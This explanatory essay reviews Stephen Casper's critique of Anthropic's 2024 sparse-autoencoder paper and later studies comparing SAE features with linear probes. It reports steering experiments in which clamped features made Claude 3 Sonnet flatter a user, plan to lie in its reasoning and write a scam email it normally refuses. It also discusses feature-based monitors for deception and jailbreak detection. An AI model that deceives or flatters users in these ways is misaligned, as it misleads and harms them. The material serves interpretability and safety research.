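# Stephen Casper's 2024 critique of Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity" and the later evidence on sparse autoencoders

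## What Anthropic's May 2024 paper did and what it tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger one, such as the language model behind a chatbot, into pieces that a person can recognise. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks produce their outputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), published on 21 May 2024, reported using SAEs to extract millions of such pieces from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Eight months earlier, the same team had shown that the method worked on a one-layer model, and a major worry since then had been that it would not work on large models. Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued on the day of publication that the paper had not shown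 SAEs to be competitive with simpler methods, and other groups have since compared the two.

### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each layer of the network contributes to them. Interpreting these numbers one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds in several unrelated contexts and a typical concept, such as bridges or sarcasm, involves many neurons. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to the letters of an alphabet, which take on meaning only in combination.

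SAEs rest on two hypotheses about why this happens. The linear representation hypothesis says that a concept corresponds to a direction. A token's activations are a list of D numbers, which mark a point in a space of D dimensions, and "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a direction in that space. The superposition hypothesis says that a model holds more concepts than it has dimensions. It can do this with little interference because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions.

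Someone who already knows which concept to look for can find its direction from labelled examples. One way is to train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total passes a threshold. A cruder way is to subtract the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The resulting direction can serve as a probe or as a steering vector, which researchers add to the activations while the model runs to push its behaviour towards the concept.

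An SAE needs no labels. It learns a whole dictionary of directions from the activations alone, in two steps. The encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a strength for each feature $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant:

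$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for every active feature, and it keeps most of the dictionary silent at any given token. (The length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ is there to close a loophole: without it, the SAE could escape the charge by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.)

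A toy example shows the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. A model has two numbers per token, and its dictionary has three features: "bridge" points along (1, 0), "fog" along (0, 1) and "code error" along (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder weights equal these directions, $b_i$ = −0.5 for each feature, the decoder's constant is zero and λ is 1. For a token with activations (3, 0.4), the encoder computes 2.5 for bridge, −0.1 for fog and −2.62 for code error, and ReLU turns the two negative values into zero. The decoder then reconstructs (2.5, 0). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 and the sparsity penalty is 2.5, so the loss is 2.91. A perfect reconstruction, with bridge at 3 and fog at 0.4, would have no error but a penalty of 3.4. Training therefore favours the slightly inaccurate reconstruction that uses fewer features. It also pulls the bridge value from 3 down to 2.5, a defect called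 shrinkage, which Templeton and colleagues believed significantly harms SAEs in practice.

The same toy case shows how to steer with a feature. The original activations are the reconstruction (2.5, 0) plus an error of (0.5, 0.4). Clamping "fog" to 4 changes the reconstruction to (2.5, 4). Adding the error back gives (3, 4.4), and the rest of the model continues from there. In the experiments on Sonnet, the team clamped the feature at every token and expressed the clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest value on the SAE's training data.

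### What the team trained

The activations came from the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Working with it takes less compute than working with the neurons inside a layer, and the team expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. The training text resembled Sonnet's pretraining data, but it included no images and did not use the dialogue format in which people talk to the model.

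The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. About 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were "dead", meaning they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million working features.

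Whether 300 active features is a lot is debatable. Burget (2024) compared the figure with a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside commentary posted two days after the paper. A commenter replied that nobody knows the right number and that it may depend on the size of the model. In April, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had described a trial on a four-layer model in which the same penalty weight of 5 left about 33 features active.

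### Do the features mean what their labels suggest?

"Scaling Monosemanticity" first tested specificity, meaning whether a feature's concept is present in the text when the feature is active. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's larger model of the same generation, scored roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, which represented the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The scale ran from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high for all four features, and weak ones scored lower. Burget judged from the plots that a feature could be trusted only at activation levels above roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few activations reach. Templeton and colleagues had picked the four features for their straightforward meanings and said that these features did not represent the dictionary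 as a whole.

The converse property, sensitivity, is whether a feature responds every time its concept appears. The team found this harder to measure and offered only a basic check. In that check, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages.

For a less selective test, the team drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random. Opus wrote an explanation of each from some of its activations, then used the explanation to predict others. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, and random features also scored higher than neurons on the specificity scale. For 82% of a random subset of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features were not simply copies of neurons. These results are the paper's strongest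 quantitative evidence because they don't depend on hand-picked cases. Neurons are a weak baseline, though, because the approach starts from the observation that they are hard to interpret.

The single feature that the team studied most closely responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so "typos in code" was too narrow a label. To test how the feature affected Sonnet's output, the team clamped it to different values. With correct code, clamping it to three times its maximum made Sonnet invent an error message. With faulty code, clamping it to minus five times its maximum made Sonnet print the result that the correct program would have given and, after a small change to the prompt, rewrite the program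 without the bug. The team warned that the rewriting was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

When Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Anthropic kept a public demonstration of this feature, *Golden Gate Claude*, online for 24 hours.

The team also looked for features that Sonnet uses in ordinary computation. When Sonnet was asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the five features whose removal most weakened the answer "Sacramento" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on that prompt, so looking only at the strongest activations would have missed it. The team called the example "somewhat cherry-picked" and found no interesting intermediate steps when they ran the same analysis on some other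 prompts.

### Safety-relevant features and gaps in the dictionary

What drew most attention to the paper in AI safety was a group of features for deception, power-seeking, flattery, bias, insecure code and dangerous content. Here too the team clamped features and compared the outputs:

| Feature | Clamped to | What Sonnet then did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times maximum | Wrote a program with a memory bug that attackers can exploit |
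| Sycophantic praise | 5 times maximum | Hailed a user who claimed to have coined "stop and smell the roses" as a genius |
| Secrecy | 5 times maximum | Planned, in its written-out reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 times maximum | Wrote a scam email, which it normally refuses to do |
| Internal conflict | 2 times maximum | Admitted that it could not "forget" a word, after claiming by default that it had |

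Each of these examples shows a sample output beside an unsteered one, and the paper gives no success rate over many prompts. The settings were also artificial, since interesting results typically required values outside the range the feature reached on the training data. Anthropic's researchers suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, when several related features would normally be active together. At roughly a hundred times the feature's maximum, the model typically produced nonsense. The clamping results therefore show that these directions can push behaviour in the expected way, but not that Sonnet relies on them in normal operation.

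The dictionary was also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a feature for it. The team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. This matters for safety because a monitor built from features cannot be relied on to detect a concept that has no feature in the dictionary.

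### The comparison with steering vectors

Probes and steering vectors existed before SAEs, and "Scaling Monosemanticity" discusses whether its results are more compelling than what those methods could have produced. It gives two main arguments for SAEs. The first is that training an SAE takes a lot of compute but only has to be done once to get millions of directions, and finding the relevant one then usually takes one or a few prompts, whereas a probe can require a new dataset for every concept. The second is that an SAE may turn up concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, the team noticed the "internal conflict" feature only when they examined which features were active just before Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten the word.

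An appendix describes the experiment. The team took seven cases where steering with a feature had already worked and where one or two positive and negative example texts were enough to find the feature. For comparison, they built a "few-shot" steering vector for each case from the same examples, by subtracting the average last-token activations on the negative texts from the average on the positive texts. They added this vector to Sonnet's activations at various strengths, adjusting the strength by hand when the output became nonsensical or failed to change.

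The vectors steered about as well as the features in two cases, gender bias and agreement. They failed in the other five, which were secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The team also listed the texts that most activated the few-shot directions, but could not tell from those texts what any of the directions represented.

The apparent five-to-two win depends largely on how the cases were selected. In every case the feature was already known to succeed, so the experiment could not have found a concept that a vector handles and a feature doesn't. One or two examples are also very few for estimating a direction, because whatever else distinguishes those texts ends up in the vector too. The people who tuned the strengths also judged the outputs, by eye. Still, a handful of examples is the right condition for testing what "Scaling Monosemanticity" claimed,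 which was only that a trained SAE saves the work of building a dataset. "Scaling Monosemanticity" says that most applications of interest may allow more examples, in which case other methods "may be as or more effective than using features", and it leaves a rigorous comparison to future work.

### The authors' own limits on their claims

"Scaling Monosemanticity" makes only cautious claims about safety. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. A feature for deception shows that the model represents deception, which one would expect of anything trained on human stories, but not that the model deceives. The team was more interested in when such features become active, for instance while a user is breaking through the model's safeguards. They saw grounds for optimism in the way features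 also responded to images, which were not in the SAEs' training data, but called this evidence very preliminary. Anthropic's public announcement was bolder, calling the work the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern large language model.

The limitation most relevant to the later dispute appears under the heading "Inability to Evaluate". Unlike most machine-learning research, "Scaling Monosemanticity" had no agreed measure of success. The team could measure reconstruction error and sparsity, and could show that the loss fell predictably with more computing power. But reconstruction error and sparsity were both proxies for interpretability, and the team had no principled way to trade one off against the other. Anthropic had made a similar admission in April about its improved training recipe, which aimed at a lower loss and "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective".

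The paper appeared on arXiv, a public preprint server, in May 2026. Apart from an added abstract and a few typographical differences, the wording of this version is the same as in 2024. It is still dated 21 May 2024, contains no new experiments, and does not mention a journal or peer review.

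## Casper's predictions, his argument and the replies

Casper had been arguing about the usefulness of interpretability since well before Anthropic's paper. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts, he asked researchers to judge interpretability tools as an engineer would, by whether they help people find and fix problems in real models. He had planned twelve posts, but added a thirteenth, *EIS XIII* (2024), in response to "Scaling Monosemanticity" on the day the paper came out. He described the post as a curt editorial, not a technical piece.

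In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Casper gave three reasons for the engineering standard. If powerful AI arrives soon, people will need tools that already work. Most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and he wanted a better balance. Applications also give a clearer signal of progress, since someone who only explores a network can't easily tell whether they are making any. He accepted that basic science can help engineers indirectly, but doubted that it would produce rigorous, useful tools by itself, partly because people had been making similar promises for interpretability since about 2017.

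### Ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before "Scaling Monosemanticity" appeared, Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. The table restates them in plain words and adds his grades from 21 May.

| | Prediction | Probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at the texts that activate a feature and judge whether they make sense together | 99% | Yes |
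| 2 | The team picks features that look interpretable and turns them up or down (streetlight edits) | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning the model through its SAE features, with better results than standard low-cost fine-tuning | 20% | No |
| 5 | Running the model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE's training data never called on ("passive scoping") | 20% | No |
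| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| 8 | Detecting unusual inputs, such as attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, because the SAE reconstructs them badly | 15% | No |
| 9 | Training the model to behave well while something disturbs its features | 10% | No |
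| 10 | Making arbitrary edits to the model, not ones picked after a look at the features | 5% | No |

Other researchers had already done things like the first three, so Casper expected them, and he did not think they would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. For several of the rest, he named the technique that an SAE would have to beat. One of these was passive scoping. Suppose a model can give bomb-making instructions, but only when a user gets around its safeguards. An SAE trained on ordinary conversations was never trained to reconstruct the activations behind that ability, so the ability may disappear if the model runs on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations. But any imperfect copy of the activations might have the same effect. Casper therefore wanted the SAE to beat both an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty and distillation, which means training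 a new model to imitate the old one.

The sixth prediction was the most borderline. Anthropic had found features for harmful behaviours and used them to change Sonnet's outputs. Casper counted this towards the third prediction but not the sixth, because the paper had not shown that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour *competitively*. In most of the safety examples, the team had clamped a feature upwards, which produced the harmful behaviour instead of removing it.

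### Did the paper underperform?

Casper wrote that the paper "underperformed expectations" and gave it a score of −0.74. A prediction with probability $p$ added $1-p$ points to the score if it came true and subtracted $p$ points if it did not. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points, and the seven failures subtracted 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.00.

A simpler way to get the same number is to subtract the number of predictions Casper expected to come true from the number that did. His ten probabilities add up to 3.74, and three of the predictions came true, so the result is 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

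This is a small shortfall. If the ten items were independent, the number achieved would have a standard deviation of about 1.02, so the paper's total was roughly 0.7 standard deviations below the expected number. Under the same assumption, Casper's probabilities imply a 43% chance of three successes or fewer, and a one-in-three chance that none of the seven harder items would happen. The actual outcome, in which only the first three items happened, was the most likely of the 1,024 possible patterns, at about 25%. The items were probably not independent, because a team that set out to test applications would have tried several of them. That makes it even more likely that none of the seven would happen.

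The sign of the score also depends on one grade. If Casper had accepted the sixth prediction, the paper would have scored +0.26. The score is therefore weak evidence that the paper fell short, and his criticism has to rest on the experiments he thought were missing.

### Hand-picked examples and missing baselines

Casper's main complaint was that the paper relied on illustrative examples and streetlight demonstrations, in which researchers test a method on cases they chose because they had already seen it work on them. Golden Gate Claude is one example. Casper said this kind of work is useful for science, but he wanted evidence that an SAE could diagnose or repair a model better than the alternatives. He cited calls, in papers going back to 2016, for interpretability research to be practically useful. He also thought the method was prone to what Bolukbasi and colleagues called an interpretability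 illusion in 2021. They found that a neuron can seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different one in another.

Casper posted the piece on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and most of those who replied agreed with at least part of it. Nobody replied as an author of the paper. One commenter thought the criticism was too strong, because it was very important to learn whether SAEs work on large models. They might have worked worse there, because of the engineering compromises that size requires, or better, because concepts need to overlap less in a large model's representations. The commenter added that independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment.

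That is a good defence of the paper's value, which Casper had not denied. It is a weaker reason for leaving the comparisons to others, because Sonnet's weights are not public. Only Anthropic could compare its features with rival methods on Sonnet, so everyone else had to use different models.

The same commenter would have been more inclined to side with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on evaluating how robust its approach was. The team did publish more tests. In *Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly described two ways to measure how accurately Claude can predict a feature's activations, and asked readers to treat them as preliminary. Those tests help assess whether people can trust a feature's label, but they don't address Casper's question of whether a feature does a job better than a linear probe.

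Another commenter asked why steering did not already count as a practical task, since steering with features that nobody had to label in advance might avoid some of the failures of training a model on human ratings. Casper, who comments as scasper, gave two reasons. First, he saw a streetlight effect, in which researchers look where it is easiest to look. A better experiment would start with a predetermined set of edits, such as the changes to stored facts studied by Meng and colleagues in 2022, and try to make them with an SAE. Second, he said that nobody had compared the SAE edits with a baseline, although researchers had many other ways to change a model's behaviour, including fine-tuning, steering vectors and changes to the training data. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because an SAE needs so much computing power before the first edit, but he still thought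 one was needed.

Casper overstated his case about the baseline. As a third commenter pointed out, the paper's appendix briefly compares features with steering vectors. But its seven cases were themselves streetlight cases, and the commenter still counted the lack of comparisons and benchmarks among the paper's main flaws. Anthropic could, for example, have checked whether clamping the sycophancy features changed Sonnet's score on an existing sycophancy test.

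This commenter also found a problem with using features as alarms. The paper includes a feature for AI systems that become uncontrollable and threaten humanity. A passage about machines programmed to "Destroy all technology other than their own" is plainly on topic, yet it was among the texts that activated the feature most weakly. If relevant texts can activate a feature this weakly, an alarm with any threshold above zero will miss some of them. Burget had concluded from four other features that weak activations were too unreliable, and if both observations hold generally, lowering the threshold would cause many false alarms. The commenter had picked the example by hand and had not read the paper closely, so it is only a reason to measure how often features miss their concept.

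A commenter who shared Casper's concerns extended his argument to enumerative safety, a long-term goal that members of Anthropic's team had often described. It means listing everything a model represents and checking that nothing on the list amounts to deception. The commenter thought that this would need far more precise results than SAEs were giving, and was more interested in less ambitious uses. The gaps in Anthropic's dictionary, such as the missing London boroughs, support the point about precision. The commenter added that, as a heuristic, it seems bad to overrate a field when one of its core aims is to catch subtle and dangerous failures.

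### Overselling

Casper's second complaint was about how Anthropic described its results. He quoted several sentences from the paper that he considered too general, including "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He called these motte-and-bailey claims, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The modest reading of the quoted sentence is well supported, since randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. A reader could also take it to mean that SAEs make large models interpretable, which the paper did not show or say. Casper added that peer review normally catches such problems and that Anthropic did not take part in it.

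Casper's most serious example was a claim that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made to the UK Parliament. The firm said that people who want AI safety rules often appeal to the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The claim also appeared in a letter to President Biden, whose signatories included the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack. The claim was false, and both Carmack and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, admitted that it was wrong. Carmack said that he had not proofread the letter. Casper wrote that Anthropic's presentation of its work "seems to have led" to a claim of this kind.

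Two commenters blamed Andreessen Horowitz. The first, who agreed with almost everything else in the post, pointed out that Anthropic had never called the problem solved. Chris Olah, the head of Anthropic's interpretability work, had told the *New York Times* that day that many challenges remained, and the paper has a section on the team's inability to evaluate its results. The second thought the proper conclusion was that Andreessen Horowitz had lied to governments.

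Casper called these points "helpful and basically fair" and said he had no disagreements. He added that the misconception must have come from somewhere, and he expected sentences like the one about large models to contribute to it. Another commenter thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that their statements are harder to misuse, but conceded that this might take more effort than it was worth.

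The concession leaves a much weaker charge, and there is little evidence for it. Casper linked to the firm's claim on the day the new paper came out, so only Anthropic's earlier work could have influenced the claim. In the passage, the firm credits "the AI sector" and does not name Anthropic. The firm also opposed regulation, which gave it its own reasons to believe, or to say, that the problem had been solved.

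### Safety washing

*EIS XIII* is remembered mostly for its harshest phrase, "safety washing", which means presenting work as a contribution to safety chiefly for its effect on reputation. Casper left open whether safety was really Anthropic's motive, but he was "beginning to be concerned" that safety washing might explain the company's recent approach better than practical safety work did. He did assert that members of the interpretability team knew of the demand for competitive tests, that Anthropic and its staff kept saying that real-world safety motivated their work, and that they had nevertheless gone on producing demonstrations.

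Commenters argued about hype at length but hardly discussed Anthropic's motive. The facts Casper listed can't establish it, because a team that sincerely believed in basic research would have behaved the same way. A record of why the team chose its experiments would be better evidence. It would count heavily against Anthropic if the team had withheld comparisons in which its method did worse, or had dropped a practical test because it would make a poor news story. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence of that kind. The paper also includes statements that don't suit a publicity exercise, such as the admission that it had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. Those caveats did little to weaken the publicity, however, because the public announcement was so much bolder.

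A third explanation for the research, besides practical safety work and reputation, is that Anthropic wanted to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that a long-term programme with this aim had historically been the interpretability team's primary focus. Over the past year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words. This supports Casper's description of the earlier research as not aimed at present-day applications. It is limited evidence of motive, since it is the company's own account and dates from two and a half years after the dispute, but it describes a plausible reason, not involving bad faith, for doing the work Casper criticised.

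### The later forecasts

Casper's next post in the sequence, in October 2024, was more hopeful. He sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour. In the lowest, pontification, researchers declare that they have interpreted something. In the second, basic science, they make a prediction from their interpretation and confirm it. The third tier is toy and streetlight demonstrations, the fourth is tools that do a useful job uniquely well or better than other techniques, and the fifth is tools that also reduce risk on balance. He put Golden Gate Claude in the third tier, along with an experiment he had praised in May on removing gender bias from a small model. He thought that researchers had barely reached the fourth. His example was 2023 work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players.

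He then made eight new predictions, this time about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Every item now required the SAE to be competitive with suitable baselines in a fair comparison. Seven of them correspond roughly to items on the old list:

| Task for an SAE | May 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a harmful behaviour that its training data contained | 25% | 60% |
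| Fix a harmful behaviour that its training data did not contain | 5% | 15% |
| Detect unusual inputs | 15% | 20% |
| Fine-tune the model through its features | 20% | 15% |
| Make arbitrary edits | 5% | 15% |
| Attack the model, or train it to resist attack, through its features | 10% | 10% |
| Guard against harmful behaviours absent from the training data | 20% | 10% |
| Find new inputs that exploit the model | not listed | 20% |

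The two columns are not strictly comparable, because any of three companies could fulfil the predictions in the second. Even so, the rise from 25% to 60% in the first row shows that Casper was far from dismissing SAEs.

A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected to using "the next paper" as the deadline, because what it contains depends on how a team divides up its work. The commenter said that if the team got a good result on any one of the eight tasks, they would probably write a paper about that task alone, and that they might equally publish a negative result or a purely scientific study of SAEs. The commenter suggested predicting what would happen by a fixed date instead. scasper replied that his probabilities added up to 165%, that he did expect about 1.65 successes from the next paper, and that he would not complain much if it did one thing really well. But under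 his scoring rule, a paper with exactly one success would score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, nearly as bad as the −0.74 he had given "Scaling Monosemanticity". The May score has the same flaw, because it penalised Anthropic for not putting several research projects into one paper.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had already set up a prediction market on the original list. In Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, people could bet play money on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet or better. The first three were already done, so a YES would have required five of the seven harder items within about a year. Mowshowitz presumed that this had not happened and gave traders a short time to argue otherwise. The market resolved NO on 2 June 2025.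 The result therefore rules out sweeping success, but researchers could have achieved anywhere from none to four of the seven.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had set a lower bar. His prediction market was on whether anyone would use an SAE, or a similar method, on a downstream task within a year and beat the baselines. When Casper wrote his October post, traders put the chance at 63%, which he thought was far too low. Later evidence on Nanda's question is mixed. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks discussed a case involving regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, where SAE features outperformed directions from supervised probes. He thought this was partly because good labelled data for the task was hard to collect. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda later judged SAEs "pretty great" for coming up with hypotheses about a model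 but worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

Casper titled the fifteenth post in his sequence "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". In a comment below it, he defended a more generous standard than his October one, which had called for both finding and fixing a harmful behaviour competitively. He assumed that researchers could steer with the relevant features once they had found them, and he reckoned that identifying the problem was 80% of the challenge in this case. In practice, he expected developers to fix the problem with ordinary fine-tuning.

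## Detecting and steering known concepts: sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Casper wanted SAEs to be compared with other techniques on tasks that matter outside interpretability. This is easiest when the concept is known in advance and labelled examples are available, because linear probes and steering vectors can then serve as baselines. These conditions also put SAEs at a disadvantage, since one of their main attractions is that they need no labels, which doesn't help when labels already exist.

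### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including patterns that separate the training examples only by coincidence. A probe restricted to a few SAE features, each representing a real concept, should have fewer such patterns to use and so generalize better to out-of-distribution data.

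The model was Gemma 2 9B, a chat model whose weights Google publishes. The team built the training set from harmful requests in one public dataset and harmless instructions in another. They added jailbreaks (texts meant to get a model past its safeguards) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some requests harmless without changing their wording, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The out-of-distribution set used other datasets, two jailbreaks absent from the training data and two new ways of making requests harmless, such as asking Gemma to repeat the text in capitals. A request counted as harmful whether or not Gemma refused it. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution ones.

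The team scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on new in-distribution data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single feature generally failed to fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well in distribution, but did clearly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

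The SAEs may have done worse because they were trained on general text rather than Gemma's conversations, so Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single feature came close to the probe.

Another experiment shows that some of the performance was lost because the SAE discarded information that the probe needed for unfamiliar requests. The team trained ordinary linear probes, with no limit on the number of features, on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes lost less than 0.003 on familiar data, but out of distribution they lost 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the fine-tuned one.

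The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Inspecting SAE features had revealed that only the harmless training set contained questions, and the team cleaned up such differences between the datasets before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them and generalised worse. The baseline also scored 0.999, so the test could show at best that SAEs were as good.

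The post became known for announcing that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", while keeping SAEs as one tool among others. The team called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Smith and colleagues thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and speculated that the field had over-invested in them, but they did not think SAEs were useless or want everyone to stop working on them.

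### More than a hundred other tasks

A single task may simply have been a bad match for the method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covered far more ground, with 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. (Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.)

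The study measured how much a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to an existing toolkit. For each dataset, the researchers trained five kinds of classifier on Gemma's activations, picked the best one on validation data and recorded its test score. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes included. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation scores on 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing them slightly lowered average test performance.

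The researchers had expected this, and hoped for better under four harder conditions:

- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Imbalanced data:** positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the total.
- **Noisy labels:** up to half of the training labels corrupted.
- **Shifted data:** eight tasks whose test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

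SAE probes gave no average improvement under any of these conditions. For the last two, where validation data would be misleading, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard form of linear probe. In one task with shifted data, the feature that best detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Across eight SAE designs, newer ones performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

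In October 2024, five months after Casper's post, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran the kind of test that Casper had complained was missing. They tested SAE features as classifiers for biology-related misuse and reported a slight advantage over probes on raw activations. Their SAE probe took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so it could catch a concept mentioned only once. The baseline took the highest value of each number in the raw activations, which makes it a poor baseline because a single activation number, unlike a feature, rarely means much by itself.

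Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token had beaten the baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then built a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and the SAE probes' win rate dropped to 8.7%. The drop amounts to only a handful of datasets, but it shows how much an apparent win can depend on the choice of baseline. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's result was spurious, because Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's dataset.

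The best result for SAEs in the study came from a grammar dataset with many wrong labels. One SAE feature for ungrammatical text did much better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, and logistic regression could also find the labelling errors.

### What a failed probe shows

Marks disputed that these experiments supported a verdict on SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, he thought a probe using a few of its features might still not generalise much better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiments tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. He was glad someone had tested it, but thought there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability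 to help with this task.

Nanda answered that the probing work was only one of several reasons for his change of mind, along with other failed applications, known defects such as missing features, and the difficulty of finding successes that were not niche or contrived. He still counted the harmful-intent result against SAEs. If the case for SAEs is that they are useful, he argued, they should work on tasks people care about, and the linear probe's success showed that a good direction existed. He would have been happy with a score slightly below the probe's. But he took a large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because it was badly trained or because harmful intent is not one of the model's own concepts.

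The result is hard to interpret because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledged, the SAE might be working as intended while the probe combines many smaller concepts into "harmful intent". Kantamneni and colleagues likewise conceded that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. So Marks is right that a sparse probe's failure alone can't show that an SAE decomposed the activations badly.

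His objection does not apply to the experiment on reconstructions, though. Those probes could use everything the SAE preserved and still did worse out of distribution, so the loss came from the SAE, not from restricting the probes to a few concepts. Marks accepted poor reconstruction as a reason to think less of SAEs specifically.

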